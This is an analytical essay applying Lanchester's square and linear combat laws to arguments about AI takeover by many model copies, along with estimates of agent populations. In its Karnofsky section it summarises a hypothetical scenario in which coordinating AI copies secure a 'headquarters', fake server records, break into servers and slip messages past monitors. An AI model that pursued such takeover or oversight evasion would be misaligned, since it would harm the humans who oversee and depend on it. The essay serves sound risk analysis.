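# Lanchester's laws, the three-to-one rule and an attacker made of many AI copies

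## What is an attacker made of many AI copies, and how many could there be?

Lanchester's laws are equations that predict the losses of two fighting forces over time from how many units each side has and how fast each unit destroys the enemy's. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published them during the First World War. The three-to-one rule is a cruder guide, under which an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared defence. Some arguments about AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people, by force or by stealth) also rest on numbers, because one trained AI model can run as thousands or millions of copies at once. A hostile system might therefore outnumber any army in history.

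Attrition is the gradual loss of fighting units to enemy action, and an attrition model is a procedure for calculating it. Suppose 1,000 riflemen attack 500 others, and each man on either side hits one enemy every 100 minutes on average. In the first minute the attackers lose about 5 men and the defenders about 10. The model subtracts these losses, starts the second minute with 995 against 490, and repeats the calculation until one side runs out of men or gives up. The force ratio, A/D, is the attacker's strength A divided by the defender's strength D, both measured in a stated unit such as soldiers or weapons. In this fight it starts at 2 and rises to 2.03 after a minute. The effectiveness of one attacker, a, or one defender, b, is the rate at which each destroys enemy units. For the riflemen, both a and b are 0.01 per minute.

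The larger force wins that fight, and its margin grows as the fight goes on. It is unclear whether the side with more AI copies would win in the same way. A literature search found no published work that applies Lanchester's equations directly to AI copies. The fullest argument from numbers, which Holden Karnofsky made in 2022, compares populations and resources but does not model how either side would lose them.

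### Weights, copies and compute capacity

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored as files. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto AI chips and gives them an input, and the chips calculate a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. One such running process is called a copy, or instance. A copy that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line is usually called an "agent", and most published counts are of agents.

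Running another copy of an AI model doesn't require training it again. It often doesn't require more chips either, because a group of chips can store the model's weights once and run many copies at the same time, keeping a separate record of what each copy has read and written. These records take up memory, so both memory and computing speed limit the number of copies. Copies of one model start out identical and come to differ only through their instructions and what they read.

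Compute capacity is the computing hardware and power available to a side. It limits how many copies the side can run and how fast they run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* that developers divide their chips between research, training and running models for customers. It measures these chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and separates the chips a company uses from the chips it owns.

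Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Training processes trillions of tokens within months, while a single copy produces perhaps tens of tokens a second. So when a training run ends, the same hardware can run a great many copies of the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, opens with that passage and also quotes a smaller figure for an older model, about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel, each producing ten words a second.

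### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published his argument as *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier writers, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had pictured an AI system far more intelligent than any person, which could hack, persuade and invent weapons in ways humans could not. Karnofsky thinks that danger is real but argues that there is reason to worry even without it. The systems in his example have no bodies and are about as capable as people, able to do whatever a human can do working remotely from a computer. He explicitly assumes that they coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. The threat in his example comes from their numbers and resources.

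His population figure uses numbers from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a 2020 forecast of how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He takes a training run of about 10^30 FLOP and a running cost of about 10^14 FLOP per second for one copy, and divides:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

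The computation used to train the system could run a single copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took, which the division leaves out. Hardware that performs 10^30 FLOP in one year can run about 317 million copies at once. Hardware that needs only three months can run about 1.3 billion, and hardware that needs two years can run about 160 million. The division also assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when running copies as when training, but in practice running copies usually achieves less.

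Karnofsky's total depends on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the system and the computing power needed to run each copy, and he chose both figures from wide ranges. His running figure is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting hers for that figure alone would reduce the total to about 30 million copies. But his training figure is on the low side of what she thought necessary, and he reports that central values for both would raise the total. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing that growth in computing power would drive progress, but finds her forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s no longer plausible. Karnofsky had already assumed an early arrival, around 2036, and noted that a later one would mean more copies. By the same logic, a system that arrives sooner, from a smaller training run,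 should start with fewer than 300 million.

Karnofsky puts the number of copies at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies would therefore outnumber the US military by more than a hundred to one, but would be outnumbered about seventeen to one by the roughly 5 billion people of working age. A force ratio means little without a stated unit and defender.

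Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as only a starting point. Copies that can do skilled work can earn money and rent more hardware with it. They can also research how to run models more efficiently, so that the hardware they already have can run more copies. He expects the population could reach billions fairly quickly, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

People could try to switch off the servers that run the copies. Karnofsky thinks that attacking those servers would cut the copies' numbers drastically if the plan became obvious while most of them were in a few places. He therefore thinks the copies would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. They might get it through human allies who rent buildings and machines in their own names, through faked records that make a company's servers appear to be doing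 their normal work, or through a deal with a government. He thinks a modest amount of safe property would be enough, because a huge population of copies takes up little space. Limiting the number of copies at the start would not remove the danger. If people allowed only a few human-level systems to run while plenty of computing power was idle or available to rent, one system that broke into enough servers could make its first copies there and use their earnings to pay for the rest.

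A different objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which would check each other. Karnofsky answers that these checks fail if the systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate, and he concludes: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That claim is central to his argument, and it depends heavily on the systems being able to coordinate. Copies that work for rival owners, under different instructions and with monitors reading their messages, would have to find each other and establish trust without being caught. Karnofsky says only that they have many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. If they could not coordinate, the number that matters would be the size of the largest group that could act together, which might be a small part of the total.

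### Estimates from real chips and models

Later estimates start from hardware that exists or is on order. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) asked how many human workers OpenAI's chips could stand in for, counting only tasks that AI systems could already do. They estimated the company's hardware for running models at about 480,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on reported ChatGPT use, was about 20 trillion, and their combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

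Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens' worth of words, and dividing by that figure gives around 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a human an hour, set by the evaluation group METR, it typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's central estimate, based on weighing the two methods, is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain does, gives only about 100,000. (The essay calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a factor of 70.)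 The choice of conversion therefore changes the estimate for one company at one date by a factor of several hundred.

Whoever runs the copies can also choose their speed. AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, projected that a leading company would run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated that they would use 6 percent of the company's computing resources. They would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The two groups would fight quite differently, though, because a fast copy can react to an event that a slow one would miss, while a larger number of slow copies can attend to more places at once.

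The newest estimate covers the world's supply of AI chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could build, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. The exact range, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents for the most capable models. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the central figure is about 1.9 billion. Because an agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, Li and Bye equate the first range with 140 to 700 million employees and the second figure with 8 billion. They compare only hours, and they warn that delays in building data centres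 could leave some of the chips idle.

| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | The computation that trained the first human-level system | Human-level copies, running for a year | About 300 million |
| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Human workers replaced, on tasks AI can do | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027, for late 2027 | 6% of one leading company's computing resources | Superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
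| Li and Bye, 2026 | All AI chips that memory supply allows through 2027 | Agents on top models, at once | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | The same chips | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at once | About 1.9 billion |

No single attacker would begin with all of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they kept that share, their portion of Li and Bye's range would be roughly 7 to 51 million agents, and fewer if they set aside chips for training. An AI system that controlled one company's machines would have fewer still.

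The limit on the number of copies is rising quickly. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference, because they have more and faster memory. A Russian news report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. It adds that the index measures calculated potential, and that the GB300 chip reached about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it on a real model, Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because its model gives the GB300 eight times the capacity of the older H200 but gives the next generation only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

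Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports an Nvidia benchmark in which one GB300 sustains 57.5 coding agents at once and one H200 sustains 1.4. That is a gain of about 41 times, compared with 8 in Epoch AI's model. The workloads differ and Nvidia sells the chips, so the lower gain is safer to plan with. In the same benchmark, one megawatt powers about 61,000 agents, so a million would need around 16 megawatts. Even if the true figure were several times higher, electricity alone would not stop an attacker with one large data centre from running millions of agents.

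### Agents at work in 2026

Observed numbers are far smaller than any of these ceilings. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. The figure covers one platform at one company and excludes everything its customers run, so it doesn't show how many copies exist worldwide. A monitor screens each of these agents' actions before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An attacker would have to get copies past such a monitor, or run them on machines without one, before they added to its strength.

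The largest group known to have worked on one task is smaller still. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* recounts OpenAI's announcement in September that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. It also reports that hundreds of agents took part in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and rewards them for reaching goals together. So large groups of copies can already cooperate, at least when they share a developer and a task. Karnofsky's scenario needs cooperation among hundreds of millions of copies, some of them working for different owners, and nobody has observed anything close to that.

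It is also unclear how much each additional copy contributes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mostly gets many problems solved sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin and expects to revise his view as more experiments come in. Phil Trammell wrote in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers could stall if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together. Both are writing about research, where the copies have to combine what they find into one answer. Breaking into ten thousand unconnected computer systems requires much less combining, so ten thousand copies might come close to doing ten thousand times as much of that work as one.

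## How do Lanchester's square and linear laws work?

Lanchester's square law applies when units can pick out any enemy and fire at it. A force's strength then grows with the square of its number of units, so 10,000 AI copies would be 100 million times as strong in a fight as one copy, even if they do only 10,000 times as much work. His linear law applies when units fight one against one, or fire without seeing what they hit. Strength then grows in proportion to the number of units, so the same copies would be 10,000 times as strong as one.

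### Where the laws came from

Lanchester published the square law in the journal *Engineering* in October 1914 and included it in his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He wanted to explain why concentration (bringing as much of one's force as possible against one part of the enemy's) mattered so much more with firearms than with swords. Sending twice as many swordsmen to one stretch of the line gains little, because only the men in front can swing their weapons, and each parries for himself against roughly one opponent. Soldiers can't parry bullets, so with modern arms, as Lanchester put it, "the enemy is prevented from killing you by your killing him first". A thousand riflemen can also all fire at the same few men.

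His example has 1,000 Blue soldiers attack 1,000 Red soldiers who stand in two separate groups of 500. With swords, Blue loses about one man for each man it kills, so it loses 500 men destroying the first group and starts the second fight with equal numbers. With rifles, Blue loses only 134 men destroying the first group and a total of 293 destroying both.

Others also worked out the law, some of them before Lanchester. M. Osipov, a Russian writer, derived it independently in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915, translated 1995) and published the first explicit formulas for how the two sides' numbers fall over time. His translators also point to two American naval officers, J. V. Chase and Bradley Fiske. Chase worked out similar results in a 1902 staff paper that stayed secret until 1972, and Fiske published a step-by-step version in 1905.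 *De Physica Belli* (Fowler, 1995), a textbook on attrition models, treats all four men as the main contributors to the basic theory.

### The square law

Suppose A attackers of effectiveness a fight D defenders of effectiveness b. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are firing at it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bD,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aA$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves a relation between the two sides' numbers:

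$$\frac{dA}{dD}=\frac{bD}{aA}\quad\Rightarrow\quad aA\,dA=bD\,dD$$

Integrating both sides and multiplying by 2 gives the square law:

$$aA^2-bD^2=\text{constant}$$

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² and bD² the "fighting strengths" of the two sides. Both shrink during the battle, but the difference between them stays what it was at the start. The side that begins stronger therefore stays stronger, and only the weaker side can fall to zero. If the starting numbers are A₀ and D₀, the attackers win when aA₀² is larger than bD₀². Setting D to zero shows how many of them remain:

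$$A_{\text{left}}=\sqrt{A_0^2-\frac{b}{a}D_0^2}$$

When bD₀² is larger, the defenders win, and the same formula with the letters exchanged gives their survivors.

The 1,000 riflemen who attacked 500 equally good ones in the previous section finish with √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866 men. Osipov worked through a closer fight, 1,000 against 800, which leaves the larger side with 600. The winner therefore loses 13 percent of its force with a two-to-one advantage and 40 percent with a five-to-four advantage.

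The equations also give the length of the battle. Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, solve them for the time T at which the weaker side reaches zero. If the attackers are the stronger side,

$$T=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{ab}}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{a}\,A_0+\sqrt{b}\,D_0}{\sqrt{a}\,A_0-\sqrt{b}\,D_0}$$

For the riflemen, who each hit one enemy every 100 minutes, this comes to about 55 minutes. The calculation has to stop there because, as Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) point out in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, if it continues, the loser's numbers become negative and the winner's start to grow. If the two strengths are equal, both sides shrink by the same fraction every minute and neither reaches zero.

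The law squares a side's numbers because having more units helps in two ways. More units fire more shots, and they also spread the enemy's fire over more targets, so each unit lasts longer. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine gun that does as much damage as sixteen rifles. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 that firepower alone would suggest. With a quarter as many men, each gunner draws four times as much fire as a rifleman would and survives a quarter as long, so he does sixteen times the damage for a quarter of the time and replaces only four riflemen.

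Lanchester called two forces equal in strength if their losses leave the ratio between them unchanged. If 500 men with magazine rifles lose 100 while 1,000 men with slower single-shot rifles lose 200, the forces are equal, since each has lost a fifth. The break-even ratio is the force ratio at which both sides lose the same fraction of their strength per unit of time. Under the square law, this happens when bD/A equals aA/D, so the break-even ratio A/D is √(b/a). To break even, a side outnumbered two to one needs four times the enemy's effectiveness, and a side outnumbered a hundred to one needs 10,000 times, though Panchev and Vitanov stress that the outnumbered side needs still more to win.

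### The linear law

Two quite different kinds of fighting lead to the linear law. One is the duel. Suppose a mountain pass has room for m pairs of swordsmen, and everyone else waits behind to replace the fallen. The attackers lose bm men per unit of time and the defenders lose am, however many are waiting. Dividing one rate by the other gives a constant, b/a, and so

$$aA-bD=\text{constant}$$

Under the linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, aA or bD. Extra men let a side fight for longer, but they don't kill anyone while they wait their turn. The law applies when the number of units in contact is the same on both sides and doesn't grow with the size of either army. Lanchester noted that this isn't quite true at the end, when the last few men on the losing side each face more than one opponent.

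The other case is unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood in which the gunners know there are enemy troops but cannot see them. A shell that lands at random is twice as likely to hit someone if twice as many people are in the wood. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bAD,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aAD$$

Here a and b are each the fraction of the enemy force that one unit destroys per unit of time. Dividing one loss rate by the other again gives b/a, so the same constant follows. A larger force still fires more, but it also gives the enemy's shells more to hit, which cancels the protection that numbers provide against aimed fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls the duel case the First Linear Law and the unaimed-fire case the Second. Both laws give the same formula for the winner's survivors,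 which is A₀ − (b/a)D₀ if the attackers win.

Spreading out helps against unaimed fire. If the defenders occupy twice the area, each shell is half as likely to hit one of them, and the attackers' effectiveness, a, falls by half. MacKay suggests placing tanks well apart along the edge of a wood, where they can aim at an enemy who can only fire back at the trees. If the enemy finds a way to aim, the scattered tanks may have to fight separately, so they need to be able to regroup quickly.

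The two laws can pick different winners for the same pair of forces:

| Forces | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 500, equally effective | Larger side wins, 866 left | Larger side wins, 500 left |
| 2,000 against 1,000 who are 3 times as effective | Larger side wins, 1,000 left | Smaller side wins, 333 left |
| 1,200 against 100 who are 16 times as effective | Larger side wins, 1,131 left | Smaller side wins, 25 left |

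The forces in the last row come from Lanchester, who imagined 1,200 riflemen facing 100 machine gunners. At long range, where neither side can aim at individuals, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner they hit, so they will lose. Lanchester advised them to charge. Even if half of them fall on the way and all the gunners survive, the remaining 600 can aim at individual gunners, and their strength is 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000. A side whose advantage is in numbers should try to fight where the square law holds, even if getting there means heavy losses.

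### What happens to a divided force

In MacKay's main example, shown in the second row of the table, 2,000 attackers meet 1,000 defenders who are three times as effective. In a single battle, the attackers' strength is 2,000², or 4 million, and the defenders' is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. The attackers win, and √(4 million − 3 million), or 1,000 of them, survive.

Now suppose the defenders can fight one half of the attackers and then the other. The first 1,000 attackers have a strength of only 1 million. Killing them all reduces the defenders' strength from 3 million to 2 million, which corresponds to about 816 defenders. Killing the second half reduces it to 1 million, leaving about 577 defenders, or 58 percent of their original force. The attackers won with half their force intact when they fought together, but they lose everyone when they fight in two halves, even though both sides have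 the same weapons and starting numbers as before.

For a force split into N equal parts that fight in turn, each part has a strength of a(A₀/N)². Adding up N of them gives aA₀²/N, so the defenders' survivors follow from

$$bD_{\text{left}}^2=bD_0^2-\frac{aA_0^2}{N}$$

Splitting a force into N parts divides its strength by N. If the 2,000 attackers arrived in ten groups of 200, about 931 of the 1,000 defenders would survive, and if they arrived in a hundred groups of 20, about 993 would. This penalty applies only if the enemy can turn its whole force on each part. MacKay points out that if both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in a single battle.

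Lanchester calculated that a navy forced to keep its fleet in two equal halves, too far apart to help each other, needs about 40 percent more ships to be as strong as a single fleet. He found the same arithmetic in Nelson's written plan for the Battle of Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. By the square law, in a conventional battle of line against line, the enemy would destroy every British ship and have about 23 left. Nelson planned to cut the enemy line in half, attack 23 ships with 32, and use the other 8 to delay the remaining 23. The British strength is then 32² + 8², or 1,088, and the enemy's is 23² + 23², or 1,058, so the British would win narrowly, with five or six ships left. The calculation assumes that all ships are equally good. The actual battle did not test it, because 27 British ships met 33 and attacked in two columns.

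### The numbers exponent

Real fighting can fall between the two laws. J. Bracken proposed a general form in 1995, which MacKay sets out. In the notation used here it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bA^qD^p,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aA^pD^q$$

The power p describes how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q describes how strongly they depend on its own. Dividing and integrating as before gives

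$$aA^{\alpha}-bD^{\alpha}=\text{constant},\qquad \alpha=1+p-q$$

The numbers exponent α is the power to which a side's numbers are raised in calculating its strength. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so α is 2. Unaimed fire has p = q = 1 and duels have p = q = 0, so α is 1 in both cases. MacKay's text gives 0 for unaimed fire, which must be a slip, since his own formula and the linear law both give 1.

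A side outnumbered n to 1 needs n^α times the enemy's effectiveness to break even. At odds of a hundred to one, it needs 100 times the effectiveness if α is 1, 1,000 times if α is 1.5 and 10,000 times if α is 2. The outcome of MacKay's undivided battle also depends on α. Doubling a force's numbers multiplies its strength by 4 if α is 2, which is enough to beat an enemy three times as effective, but by only about 2.8 if α is 1.5, which is not enough. Splitting a force into N parts divides its strength by N^(α−1), so there is no penalty for splitting it if α is 1.

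A weakness of the general form is that an analyst chooses Bracken's p and q to fit the records of a battle, whereas Lanchester derived 2 and 1 from a description of how the units fight. MacKay calls moving away from clear assumptions in this way "always a dangerous path".

A single exponent may also be wrong for forces of very different sizes. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) describes a case in which a side's total firepower rises in proportion to its numbers while it is small and levels off once it is large. Small forces then follow the square law and very large ones the linear law. This seems plausible wherever units compete for space or targets, so a rule measured on a few hundred units could overstate what a few million would achieve.

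### Too many attackers, or a target-rich battle

MacKay gives a more extreme version of this problem. Suppose a huge force attacks a small one that is far more effective, and everyone can aim. The square law may favour the huge force by a wide margin. But there are many attackers for each defender, and they may not all be able to bring their weapons to bear. The defenders, meanwhile, never have to search for a target. MacKay models the early part of such a battle with different equations for the two sides:

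$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bD\,\frac{A}{A_0},\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aD$$

The defenders begin by killing at their full rate, and slow down as attackers become scarcer. The attackers kill at a rate that depends on how many defenders there are to shoot at. It is as if only one attacker could fire effectively at each defender, while the rest waited. The defenders' numbers halve at regular intervals, and when half of them are gone the number of attackers left is

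$$A=A_0\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{bD_0}{2aA_0}\right)$$

What matters here is the ratio of bD₀ to aA₀, and those are the two sides' strengths under the linear law. For example, let 10,000 attackers face 100 defenders who are each 1,000 times as effective. Under the square law the attackers are ten times as strong and should win with about 9,490 survivors. Under the linear law the defenders are ten times as strong. MacKay's equations leave only about 67 attackers by the time 50 defenders have fallen. The attackers are then too few to get in each other's way, so the ordinary aimed-fire equations apply again, and the 50 defenders win almost without further loss. (MacKay warns that in other cases the defenders could win the early stages and still lose the battle.)

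The result depends heavily on how many attackers can engage one defender at once. If ten could, instead of one, the defenders would die ten times as fast and the ratio would drop from 10 to 1. About 6,070 attackers would then remain when half the defenders had fallen, and go on to win. So even with aimed fire, whether the square law applies depends on how many of the larger side's units can act against the same target at once, not just on total numbers.

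### What the square law assumes

Every unit can reach every enemy. Lanchester said that the law holds "in the open" and does not apply to a small force that has hidden or dug in. Osipov noticed a similar problem with unequal battle lines, because the men at the ends of the longer line have nobody opposite them. He set this aside as unimportant for small or moderate differences in numbers. Lanchester expected fleets of ships and aircraft to fit the assumption better than armies, since gunners at sea always aim at a particular ship and aircraft can attack from above and below as well as from the sides. (For aircraft, Horwood, MacKay and Price later found in the records of several air campaigns that the square law doesn't hold.)

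The square law assumes that soldiers shift their fire at once to surviving targets, without wasting shots on the dead or time looking for the next enemy. If they can't see whether they have hit anything, their fire becomes unaimed and the linear law applies. If only one side is hidden, its strength follows the linear law and the exposed side's follows the square law. The guerrilla version of the equations is based on this case.

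The square law assumes that neither side receives reinforcements. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states this condition, along with the condition that each unit can target the enemy directly. Fresh units that join a force still in action add to its numbers before the squaring, so they can add a great deal of strength. Units that arrive after the first force is dead fight as a separate army, so the two forces' numbers are squared separately and the total is smaller. Lanchester imagined the extreme case, an endless stream of tiny detachments that each face a large army alone. Their combined fighting value is zero, however many there are in total.

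The formulas for survivors assume that neither side retreats and the battle continues to the last man, but real armies usually stop long before that. Osipov supposed that a side gives up after losing about 20 percent of its men, although his translators say that analysts no longer accept a fixed threshold. If both sides have the same breaking point, the stronger side still wins, because it always loses a smaller fraction of its force. Different breaking points can reverse the result. If 500 riflemen fight 1,000 equally good ones under the square law, the larger side has lost about 46 men, or 4.6 percent, by the time the smaller side has lost 100, or 20 percent. The larger side would lose the battle if its men fled after 4 percent losses while the smaller side kept fighting.

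The laws assume that all units on a side are identical. For a mixed force, MacKay shows that the correct strength is the square of the total number of units, times their average effectiveness. Some military courses instead count each tank as, say, 30 soldiers, so that 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks become 1,600 units. Squaring 1,600 gives a strength of 2.56 million, while the correct method gives 1.63 million. The mistake is to treat the tanks' quality as extra numbers, when 20 tanks do not give the enemy 600 separate targets. Osipov also converted cannon into riflemen, at about 100 men per gun, but his conversion is valid because the cannon in his equations suffer no losses.

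An analyst can count single soldiers or squads of ten and get the same answer, provided that a squad fights no better than ten separate soldiers. Counting squads divides the number of units by ten and changes each unit's effectiveness to match, so the same side wins with the same fraction of its force surviving. If soldiers in a squad protect each other or fight better together, the choice of unit affects the answer.

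The equations also treat fire as a steady stream in which each shot does a little damage. That suits rifles, but missiles arrive in a few large volleys and the target can shoot some of them down, so analysts model missile combat with the salvo equations instead.

### What chance changes

Lanchester's equations always give the same result for the same starting numbers. Lanchester himself warned that a law based on averages cannot hold strictly when only a few men are left. In the version that Kearney and Martin study, units die one at a time and chance decides which side loses the next one. With aimed fire, the probability that it is an attacker is

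$$\frac{bD}{aA+bD}$$

When 12 units fight 10 equally effective ones, the larger side always wins under the original equations, with between 6 and 7 survivors. When chance is included, it wins about 77 percent of the time. In another example, 6 units fight 5 that are twice as effective. The 6 are the weaker side, with a strength of 36 against 50, but still win about 31 percent of the time.

Chance matters less as the forces grow. Under Kearney and Martin's approximation, a side with 120 units has about a 99 percent chance of beating a side with 100, and a side with 1,200 is practically certain to beat one with 1,000. The number of survivors in a lopsided battle is also likely to be close to what the original equations give.

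When two sides are evenly matched, Lanchester's equations predict no survivors on either side, but in practice one side gets ahead by luck and its lead then grows. The expected number of survivors is about 1.05 times N^(3/4), where N is the number of units each side starts with. That is about 33 units if 100 fight 100, and about 1,050 if 10,000 fight 10,000.

Random effects shrink in large battles because each loss is a separate event, so good and bad luck tend to average out. A single event that destroyed half of one side would not average out, and neither version of the equations includes one.

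## Do real battles follow Lanchester's laws?

Records of real battles do not consistently support any one of Lanchester's laws. Analysts who fit the equations to these records have estimated the numbers exponent α at anywhere from about 0 to more than 2, sometimes for the same battle. Studies that compare many battles often put α below 1, which would mean that numbers matter less than even the linear law implies. But those low values probably reflect how commanders use large armies more than how much an extra unit helps.

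### Early tests with daily records

A proper test needs both sides' strength and losses for each day of a battle, but for most historical battles only the totals at the start and end survive. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, point out that the totals from one battle support the square law and the linear law equally well. An analyst can choose values for the two sides' effectiveness to suit either law.

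J. H. Engel published the first test with daily data in 1954, using the Battle of Iwo Jima, in which US forces captured a small Japanese island in early 1945. He knew the strength of the US force on each day, but only the starting and final strength of the Japanese. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) reports that the square law matched the daily US losses and the total Japanese losses reasonably well. *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* (Perry, 2009) adds that the match is good only if the calculation includes reinforcements.

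Engel's study gives the law only limited support. He had no daily count of the Japanese troops, so he had to calculate their daily numbers from the equations he was testing. He gave no measure of how well the law fitted and accepted that other versions of it might fit too. Iwo Jima also matched the law's assumptions unusually closely, because the defenders could neither retreat nor bring in fresh troops.

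D. S. Hartley and R. L. Helmbold (1995) had less success with the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, for which they modelled only US casualties. A single square law with constant effectiveness did not fit, but the fit improved when they treated the campaign as three separate battles, each lasting six or seven days. They concluded that the square law was unproven as a general rule but could not be ruled out.

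### The Ardennes campaign

In 1989 the US Army gained a much better source, a database with daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944–45. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, gave each soldier, tank, armoured carrier and artillery piece a weight and added the weights to get one strength figure per side. He then tried a grid of exponent values on 10 of the 33 days. The linear law (α = 1) fitted best.

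R. D. Fricker reached a different answer in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998). He used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and counted all reinforcements as present from the start. His best fit was the "logarithmic law", in which p is 0 and q is 1. Under this law, each side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's, and α is 0. Dinges notes that this could describe an army that loses most of its men to disease or desertion, but it is a strange result for a campaign of tank and artillery battles.

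Hartley analysed the Ardennes data and favoured a mixture of the logarithmic and linear laws. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) returned to the square law and improved its fit by adding one variable for tactics and another for a shift in time. Analysts have therefore fitted every basic version of the equations to this one campaign.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why. Many different combinations of exponents fit the records about equally well, so small changes in method can greatly change which exponents fit best. None of the combinations fits well. R², a common measure of fit, is 1 if a model predicts every day's losses exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average loss each day. Pincombe and colleagues report that R² in this study was about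 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, whichever law was used.

Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice of law does not matter, because with the right coefficients all of them give about the same result. That can only be true within the range of the data. In the Kursk records, total Soviet manpower was always between 1.4 and 1.7 times the German figure. Such a narrow range provides little evidence about the exponent and none about a fight at a hundred to one, where the choice of law matters enormously.

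### The Battle of Kursk

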